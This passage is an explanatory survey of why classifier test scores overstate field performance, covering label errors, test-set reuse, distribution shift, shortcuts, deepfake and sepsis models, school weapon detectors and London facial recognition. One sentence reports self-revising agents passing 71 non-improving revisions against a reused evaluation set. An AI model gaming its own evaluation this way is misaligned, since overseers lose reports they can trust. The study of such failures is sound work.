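Wrong labels can raise or lower a test score. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, but correcting or removing them did not change how the benchmarks ranked models. Correcting labels can change overall accuracy by at most the share of labels corrected, but it can change recall for a rare class by much more.

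The most relevant label error for the camera is an unlabelled person. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, has such errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) looked for pedestrians who are visible in KITTI's images but missing from its annotations. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also found misplaced boxes and wrong class labels, and most of the errors involved small objects. People far from the car appear small, so the labels are probably least reliable where early detection would help most.

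Suppose 30 of the camera's 9,000 "clear path" images contain an unlabelled person, and the camera classified 25 of them as "clear path" and 5 as "person". The original report counts the 25 misses as correct answers and the 5 detections as false alarms. With the right labels, recall drops from 0.60 to 65/130, or 0.50, while precision rises from 0.80 to 65/75, or 0.87. Mislabelling one "clear path" image in 300 is enough to cause these changes. Labellers also tend to overlook the same kinds of people in training and test images, so a classifier that learns to ignore distant pedestrians may score higher for doing so.

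### Years of tuning on the same images

Textbook writers warn about reusing a test set more than about any other fault. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers, and many researchers tuned their models directly on its test images. If this inflated their scores, the models should do worse on new images from the same source.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to see whether the original ones were too easy. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to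 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

drop = effect of tuning on the old test set + difference between the two sources + sampling error

With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, so it can't explain the result. To separate the other two parts, they compared many models. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning. If tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and the lead grew. On CIFAR-10, the relation was roughly

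new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

A model with 90% accuracy on the old test set would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. The better model's lead would grow from 5 points to more than 8. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that tuning was unlikely to explain the drop. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which wouldn't show up in this comparison.

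In their ImageNet experiment, accuracy also depended heavily on which images the makers kept. Workers had judged whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, and Recht and colleagues used these judgments to build three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the old test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original level of agreement among workers, 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points higher on the images with the most agreement.

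Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to an error in that matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so a confusing image could get a high score by luck. The new images came from an unfiltered pool with many confusing images, whereas the original ones had already passed a filter. A new image with 7 votes out of 10 was therefore likely to be more confusing than an original image with the same score. When they asked 40 workers about each image, the average share of votes was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the error, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

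More recent evidence also indicates that tuning on the test set usually does little harm on large benchmarks. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models. They chose each design's settings, such as the learning rate, once on validation data and once on the test data, trying 30 combinations each time. Choosing on the test data raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half of the runs it made no difference. On two smaller benchmarks, the gain was about 0.7 to 1.6 points. Rankings stayed almost the same as long as all models were tuned the same way.

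The camera has only 100 test images of people, so choosing models by their test scores can inflate its results much more. By the earlier estimate, picking the best of ten unrelated models adds about seven points to measured recall. Fregonara and colleagues also chose their settings at random, whereas a developer who studies each result before trying the next idea can fit the test set more closely. In addition, they measured only one search rather than years of searches by many groups.

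Two other recent papers describe cases where reusing a test set does more damage. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a benchmark scores models on several criteria, the extra test data needed to keep the results valid grows exponentially with the number of criteria, over a certain range. Someone who reads a class-wise report after every experiment gets this kind of feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested automated agents that keep revising themselves and check each revision against the same evaluation set. Even with 10,000 evaluation items, one existing method accepted 71 revisions that brought no real improvement.

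### Choosing what to hold out

Most of these faults have the same remedy, which is to decide what will be new in use and keep all of it out of training:

| What will be new in use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Trips along familiar streets | Whole drives |
| Patients at a familiar hospital | All images of a patient |
| Streets, hospitals or data sources | Whole sites or datasets |
| Inputs from next year | The latest period |

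Holding out single frames is right only if the classifier will be used on more frames from the drives in its training data, which almost never happens. Several rows can apply at once. For example, a camera that goes to new cities next year needs a test on later images from cities absent from training. The validation data need the same kind of split, or the developers will choose the model that has best memorized the streets in the training data.

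Stricter splits can understate performance at sites that the training data already cover. Suppose the cameras hang permanently at ten crossings, and the developers have training images from all ten. Training on images of each crossing is then a legitimate advantage, and a test that holds out a whole crossing removes it. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. The fair test here uses images from a later period at the same ten crossings.

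Holding out a site also leaves less data for training. In the dental study, the models trained on about 3,600 images in the ordinary cross-validation, but on about 1,900 or 2,600 in the test across clinics. Some of the small drop between clinics may come from the smaller training sets. Fomin notes that leaving out a dataset can be too lenient as well as too strict. If all the datasets share a method of collection, the held-out one will still resemble the others more than real traffic does.

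When a camera will work at both old and new sites, the developers can run both tests and weight the results. If recall is 0.55 in a later period at familiar sites and 0.40 at new ones, and 30% of the people the camera films will be at new sites, the expected recall is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 0.51. Recall at new sites is harder to estimate precisely because its uncertainty depends mainly on how many sites the developers held out.

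## How much do classifiers lose in the field, and through what mechanisms?

Researchers have measured losses in the field that range from nothing to almost all of a classifier's skill. Label shift, in which only the class frequencies change, explains some of these losses. Most of the rest come from four other kinds of distribution shift:

- Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Fog changes how people look to the camera, but a person in fog is still a person.
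- Under concept shift, the right answer itself changes. For example, the operators might decide that cyclists, whom the labellers called vehicles, now count as people.
- Under subpopulation shift, each class contains the same kinds of case as before but in new proportions, such as more people at night.
- Some inputs may belong to a kind that the developers never collected.

Real deployments usually combine several of these, and few studies can say how much each contributed.

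### New sites and new sensors

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the test data come from other cameras, hospitals, countries, users or years than the training data, or in which the score is that of the worst-served group. They trained standard models of the time and compared their results on familiar and unfamiliar data. The table shows six of the comparisons that involve new places, equipment, periods or sources:

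| Task | What is new | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in wildlife photos | Camera locations | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
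| Completing program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The error rate for tumours more than quadrupled, from 6.8% to 29.7%. Both tumour test sets had equal numbers of images with and without a tumour, so class frequencies can't explain the rise. They may explain part of the drop for wildlife, because each camera location has its own mix of species and macro F1 depends on that mix.

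Scores can also drop because the new data are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained on it. For wheat, cells and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new data and tested both models on the new data. The "familiar" column gives the second model's score, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the first model lost by never having seen such data. The wildlife and tumour figures lack this control.

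Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to handle such shifts. On the tumour task, all three did worse than ordinary training, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

These models were small by today's standards. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models for tissue images with two older networks (ResNets) on four datasets. They grouped similar images into clusters and held out whole clusters, so that the test images looked different from the training images. The better foundation models lost about 0.07 of ROC area on average compared with random splits, while some smaller foundation models and ResNets lost up to 0.36. Models with more than about 600 million parameters did no better than mid-sized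 ones.

So pretraining narrows the gap, at least when clusters stand in for hospitals. But the largest average loss, 0.23, was on a dataset whose random splits put the same patients in the training and test sets, so some of that loss is due to leakage inflating the random-split score. Yajnik and colleagues also searched for the most damaging version of several ordinary image changes. Averaged over mild and severe versions, the ROC area mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 for blurring, rotation and cropping. It fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, the properties most likely to change with a new sensor.

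Wildlife cameras provide a more direct test. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology, on images from 546 fixed cameras without further training. Its balanced accuracy (macro recall) was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. An average over all the cameras would therefore have been a poor guide to accuracy at any particular one, and Jeon and colleagues list predicting where the model will work as an open question.

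Training the model on a camera's own past images, the obvious remedy, can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues list balanced accuracy on the following period's images for 20 of the cameras. It averaged 75.8% for the original model and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on everything the camera had recorded so far. At one camera it fell from 84% to 33%. Some species had hardly appeared yet, and both the animals and the scenery changed between periods. A method that adjusts fewer parameters and compensates for rare classes brought the average to 82.2%.

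Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Jeon and colleagues kept only images in which a separate detector had found an animal with high confidence, told the model which species to expect at each site, and evaluated the rarest species separately. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP, a general-purpose image model, scored consistently low on the wildlife and satellite data from *WILDS* until it was fine-tuned. *WildIng* (2026) describes wildlife models based on CLIP as often performing poorly in new regions.

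### Models that recognise the hospital

A shortcut is a clue that correlates with the class in a classifier's training data but has no lasting connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied about 158,000 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

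A neural network trained on X-rays from two sources had an ROC area of 0.93 on held-out images from those sources and 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University. A separate network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Possible clues include the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right.

A program can score well by recognising the hospital, without using any signs of disease. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai image the same high risk and every NIH image the same low one. A random pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai about 92% of the time, and a random healthy case comes from the NIH about 80% of the time. Both happen together, and the program ranks the pair correctly, about 73% of the time. The two images come from the same place about 25% of the time, which produces a tie, and a tie counts as half. The program's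 ROC area is therefore about 0.86. At a single new hospital, it would be 0.50, because every image would get the same risk.

Zech and colleagues also made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's. The score on the pooled test data rose, but the score at the third hospital did not. This experiment is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the drop from 0.93 to 0.82, which could also reflect differences in patients or in how each hospital labelled its images.

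Foundation models have not removed the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on tissue images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and all ten models strongly encoded these differences. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the output of all but one of the models. A model can encode the hospital without relying on it, but De Jong and colleagues found that when the models got the type of cancer wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

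*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data were generally more robust, but none was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured the robustness of 20 models on three benchmarks and found nearly the same ranking on each, so buyers can at least compare models on robustness.

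### Subtypes hidden inside a class

Class-wise results combine the subtypes within each class. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on a public collection of chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Most of the positive test images showed patients who already had one.

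The classifier's ROC area was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients without a drain are untreated, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis. The classifier was using the drain as a shortcut, and its overall ROC area was high because the test set contained so many treated patients. The original dataset had no labels for drains, so Oakden-Rayner and her colleagues found the problem by having a radiologist add them.

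The camera's recall of 0.60 could hide a similar split. Suppose 80 of its 100 people were filmed by day and 20 at night, and it found 56 of the first group (0.70) and 4 of the second (0.20). In general,

field recall = Σ (share of people in subtype s) × (recall for subtype s)

If half of the people on a winter commuter route walk in the dark, recall falls to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45, even though people are as common as before and the camera handles each kind of image as it did in the test. Developers can predict this loss if they know the new mix, have labelled the subtypes and have tested enough of each. Here the prediction would be rough, because the 0.20 comes from only 4 of 20, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.08 to 0.42.

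*WILDS* includes a dataset of online comments with known subtypes. A toxic-comment classifier had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its worst result for comments that mention a particular group, such as Muslims or women, was 56.0%. That gap overstates the effect of the groups, because the 56.0% is a recall for one class within one group. A classifier that missed many toxic comments of every kind would also show a gap. Training that concentrated on the group with the worst results raised the 56.0% to 70.0%. This was the only clear success for the special training methods that Koh and colleagues tried.

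### Same test score, different field performance

Two classifiers can have the same test results and still behave differently in the field. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order in which it processes the images.

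The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images, where average accuracy was only about 20%. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in medical models. Copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease scored almost the same on images from familiar cameras but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

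A classifier is underspecified when many solutions fit the training data and score equally well on the test, so that developers get one of them by chance. One trained copy may rely more on outlines and another more on texture. The two can score the same on the test but perform differently on field images that have lost their texture.

This makes a common check less reliable. If the camera's developers retrain its classifier each month and check that recall for people is still 0.60, the new version may still find fewer people at night than the old one did. They would have to test each version in the conditions that matter, because an earlier version's results may not carry over even when the code and data are unchanged.

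### Content that changes after training

Street scenes change slowly, but deepfakes change as fast as the tools that make them. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through the detection service TrueMedia.org. They then ran open-source detectors on this material and compared the results with those on the datasets from the detectors' original publications. Four of the detectors illustrate the range:

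| Detector | Medium | ROC area, original data | ROC area, 2024 | Recall, original data | Recall, 2024 | Precision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Chandra and colleagues give the average loss of ROC area as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their figures for the individual video detectors work out to about 41%. These percentages understate the loss of skill because guessing already gives an area of 0.50. A detector that drops from 1.00 to 0.50, a 50% loss, does no better than guessing.

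The detector NPR missed 71% of the fake images, while UFD and P3 labeled almost every image fake. UFD's ROC area fell from 0.94 to 0.56, but its F1 rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. About 61% of the images were fake, so labeling every image fake would give an F1 of 0.76.

Some of the losses have identifiable causes. Two of the video detectors were on average 21 points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Training on part of the 2024 data cut this difference to 5 points. Even for the retrained audio detectors, background music raised the share of missed fakes by 26 points.

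The collection is harder than an average feed, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. It fairly represents what reaches fact-checkers, but results on it probably understate how well the same detectors would do on everything posted in 2024. The audio results favour commercial detectors, since the labellers sometimes used those detectors' verdicts to decide what was fake. The best commercial products did better than the open-source ones, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.71 on images, but none reached 90% accuracy.

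Chandra and colleagues also retrained open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The approach behind UFD reached only 63% accuracy on images, while always answering "fake" would have scored 61%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used the same split but tried other pretrained networks, adjusted all of the weights instead of only the last layer, and searched for better training settings. They raised accuracy to 81%, close to the 82% of the best commercial detector.

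So part of the poor result after retraining came from how the detectors were trained, not from the difficulty of the images. But the 81% is a held-out test score. The training and test images came from the same collection and year, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector would do on fakes from 2026.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, argue that detectors need a constant supply of new fakes. They work for BitMind, which sells such a detector. They report ROC areas of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on the 2024 collection, without tuning the detector to it. Newer versions did better on fakes from generators new to an older version, raising the area for images from 0.842 to 0.902. But at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the detector found only 24% of the fake videos in the 2024 collection. If 1 video in 100 were fake, about four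 out of five of its alarms would be false.

New content can also leave a classifier with the wrong threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. Several detectors ranked the images well but made poor decisions at their default threshold. An operator could recover part of that loss without retraining by using some recent labelled images to reset the threshold. But 21 real images are too few to estimate any detector's false positive rate precisely.

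### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported areas under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but found only 33% of those with sepsis, with a precision of 12%. It caught 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly and missed 1,709 others with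 sepsis.

One reason for the gap is probably that the two evaluations defined success differently. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis and defined sepsis by clinical criteria, whereas Epic had relied partly on billing codes. This is close to concept shift, because the label used in development was not the event doctors wanted to predict.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study by another Michigan team, examined how the model's accuracy depended on timing in about 77,000 hospital stays. The model's ROC area was 0.87 when the team included scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection.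 The model was apparently responding largely to the doctors' own suspicions, which are recorded in their orders, so it was little help to doctors who did not yet suspect an infection.

Other hospitals can expect different figures. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the model tended to perform worse where sepsis was more common. Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Training locally may help with differences in population, but it would not by itself stop a model from relying on what doctors have already done.

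### Weapon detectors in schools

A classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them to every object, even a kind of object that nobody thought to include in the data. In November 2026, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a detector meant to determine whether students were carrying weapons. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) had reported that the school was joining a pilot expected to include 15 districts. The system, made by CurvePoint, uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras and detects changes in how radio waves bounce off people and their belongings.

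According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the detector kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The hope had been for 95% accuracy, which could have made it the school's main security system, but Superintendent Mark Holtzman said it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a testing and evaluation site, not an operational deployment, and attributed the problems to environmental conditions.

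If Smith's description is right, the pilot did what a field test should do, and the school got its money back. Neither side has published alarm counts or a test set, so we can't tell whether the detector was never tested on water bottles or was tested on them and failed. The target was also a poor one. If 1,000 unarmed students enter each morning and the detector is right about 95% of them, it raises 50 false alarms a day, and the 95% figure doesn't show how many weapons it would find.

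In Baltimore County, Maryland, the classifier's mistake was the first of several. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches security camera images for guns. On October 20, 2025, it raised an alarm about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of crisps. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23.

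According to the students' lawsuit, as described by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed Allen and three friends. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the principal had used a phone to zoom in on the student's hand and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The state's inspector general for education investigated.

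The review step worked within two minutes, but people outside that step also received the alert and acted on it. The company attributed the false alert to lighting and other image problems that made the bag look like a gun, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no bias in the software. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and has asked whether the principal would have alerted the police about white students.

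Staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If staff judged these alerts correctly, precision for real threats was below 1%, so how people respond to an alert matters more than the classifier. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, and that they found no weapon there either.

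### Cases where performance held up

Some classifiers have done about as well in use as in their tests. One of the best studied is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness visible in photographs of the retina. Its ROC area was 0.99 in the first published tests, in 2016. *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy in India* (Gulshan, Rajan and colleagues, 2019) reports its results on 3,049 patients at two Indian eye hospitals. The ROC areas were 0.96 and 0.98, and recall was 89% and 92%, at least as high as that of most of the human graders.

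The previous results came from a study, whereas Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked routine use in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. They drew a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites in southern India between 2019 and 2023 and had specialists grade the photographs. For severe disease, recall was 97.0% (interval 92.6% to 99.2%), and the system correctly cleared 96.4% of the patients without it. Precision was 51%, as those two rates imply when 3.7% of patients have severe disease. Any severe cases the system underrated still received a grade high enough for a referral.

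These figures cover only the 3,941 of 4,537 patients whose photographs were usable. Usable photographs can be harder to get elsewhere. When Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the same technology in clinics in Thailand, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poorly darkened rooms. Patients whose images it rejected got no result, even if its recall on the accepted images was excellent.

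Breast screening has the best evidence from randomised trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had either standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Their reading workload fell by 44% with AI, and false positives hardly changed (1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without).

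Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more that would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and recall was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women in routine screening. Radiologists there also found more cancers when they used AI (6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7), but they chose when to use it.

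These studies measured radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. The software may have been less accurate in the clinic than in testing and still helped, because radiologists read every mammogram. The combined result is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the software, but it doesn't show whether the software would work well without radiologists.

The Indian and Swedish programmes shared three features that the sepsis model lacked. Their cameras and procedures were fairly standard, the condition was visible in the image itself, and the developers had tested on patients from several places before routine use. These features are a plausible explanation for the different results, but nobody has varied them in an experiment.

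### How common are large drops?

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on data from the original source and on data from elsewhere. Performance was lower on the outside data for 70 of them (81%), but the drop was at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for only 42 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

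Selective reporting could distort these shares in either direction. Developers who expect a large drop have less reason to test their algorithm elsewhere, and those who find one have less reason to publish it. Most algorithms never get an outside test. The share of algorithms on sale that would show a large drop could therefore be higher than 24%.

Researchers who study failures have the opposite incentive. Koh and colleagues state that they chose the *WILDS* datasets because performance on them dropped. They also list five datasets with real shifts that caused no large drop. One covers object recognition in driving scenes from different locations, which is the closest to the camera example. The others include reviews from Amazon and Yelp. An average over the ten *WILDS* datasets therefore cannot show how often shifts do harm. News reports are even more selective, because a weapon detector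 that works without incident rarely makes the news.

With small test sets, some outside results will also be lower than the original by chance, and others higher. The original scores are likely to be a little too high wherever developers published the best of several candidates.

### When field accuracy follows test accuracy

Classifiers that do better on the test usually also do better after a shift, although the size of the drop is hard to predict. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared hundreds of models on pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, including the wildlife and satellite data from *WILDS*. In plots of accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the familiar data, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

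The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. Writing Φ⁻¹ for this conversion,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

The results of Recht and colleagues on their new CIFAR-10 test fit this pattern. Their line had a slope of 1.69 in ordinary percentages, but on the probit scale, the results between 90% and 95% test accuracy have a slope of about 1 and an intercept b of about −0.5. If the camera's recall followed such a line, it would fall from 0.60 in the test to 0.40 on the street, and the rival's would fall from 0.70 to 0.51, so the rival would still be ahead.

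Models pretrained on very large and varied datasets, such as CLIP, sometimes lie above the line, so they lose less accuracy in the field than their test accuracy would predict. This is probably the best evidence that such pretraining does more than raise test scores.

There are clear exceptions. Miller and colleagues found no tight relationship for tumour images from different hospitals or for some kinds of image noise. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the relationship can reverse, so that the models with the best test scores do worst after the shift. This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut that raises its test score but causes errors elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, obtained the same reversal from noisy labels combined with irrelevant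 features that a model can use to memorise those labels. The 50 copies studied by D'Amour and colleagues are also an exception, because their test scores were nearly equal but their accuracy on pixelated images was not.

Like the *ImageNot* comparison, these studies mostly measure overall accuracy, so they are a weaker guide to one rare class or a narrow lead. They also can't be used to forecast a single classifier's field performance, because a and b depend on the particular shift. To estimate a and b for the street where the camera will hang, the developers would need labelled images from that street, and they could use those images to measure the classifier's recall directly.

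## How can field performance be measured when most inputs have no label?

In ordinary use, only some of a classifier's inputs get labels. For example, when a camera reports a person, someone can check the frame, but nobody checks the frames it classifies as clear. Statisticians call this partial verification. The operators soon learn the camera's precision, but not how many people it misses, because the misses are in the unchecked frames.

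On the quiet road, where people appear in 1 frame in 1,000, the camera flags about 211 of every 100,000 frames as "person". A reviewer who checks all the flagged frames will find that 60 are correct, a precision of 0.28. Recall computed from the same frames would be 1.00 however bad the camera was, because the only people in them are the ones it found. A complaint or a collision may reveal a few misses, but these give only a minimum count.

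Labels can also arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions card fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer disputes a charge, and loan defaults, which happen months after the lending decision. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank can't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

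### Police facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, based on 10 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned. Like the police figure for the subway scanners, this rate is close to the false positive rate and doesn't measure how often an alert is wrong.

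The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment from January to mid-October 2026. Its rows add up to about 2,880 alerts from 4.65 million faces. Seventeen alerts were confirmed false, which is 0.0004% of faces and 0.6% of alerts. The gap between the two rates can be many more percentage points on a single day. In Croydon on January 9, one of nine alerts (11%) was false, but the listed rate is 0.01% because it is a share of the 7,720 faces scanned.

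Precision was high by either calculation. A few rows don't add up, and about 50 further alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed. If all of those alerts were false, precision would still be about 97%.

Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many of the roughly 18,000 people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The record doesn't include misses, and officers would have no way to count them. The match threshold was at least 0.64 at every deployment. Raising it would probably improve the published rate but lower recall.

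A low false alert rate can mean little, because a system that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. One false match in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%, about half the Metropolitan Police's figure for 2026.

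Small counts also make it hard to compare groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the 2025 figures involved black people. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends partly on the share of passers-by who were black. If that share was below about 44% and false alerts fell on passers-by at random, eight or more of the ten would involve black people less than 2.5% of the time. The deployment record doesn't list the ethnicity of the people scanned.

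### Auditing the frames that nobody checked

The direct way to find misses is to label some of the unflagged frames. On the quiet road, 40 missed people are spread over 99,789 such frames. If labellers check 2,000 of these at random, they can expect to find 0.8 misses. Each miss they find stands for about 50 in the whole collection:

| Misses found | Chance | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
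|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 36% | 50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 14% | 100 | 0.38 |
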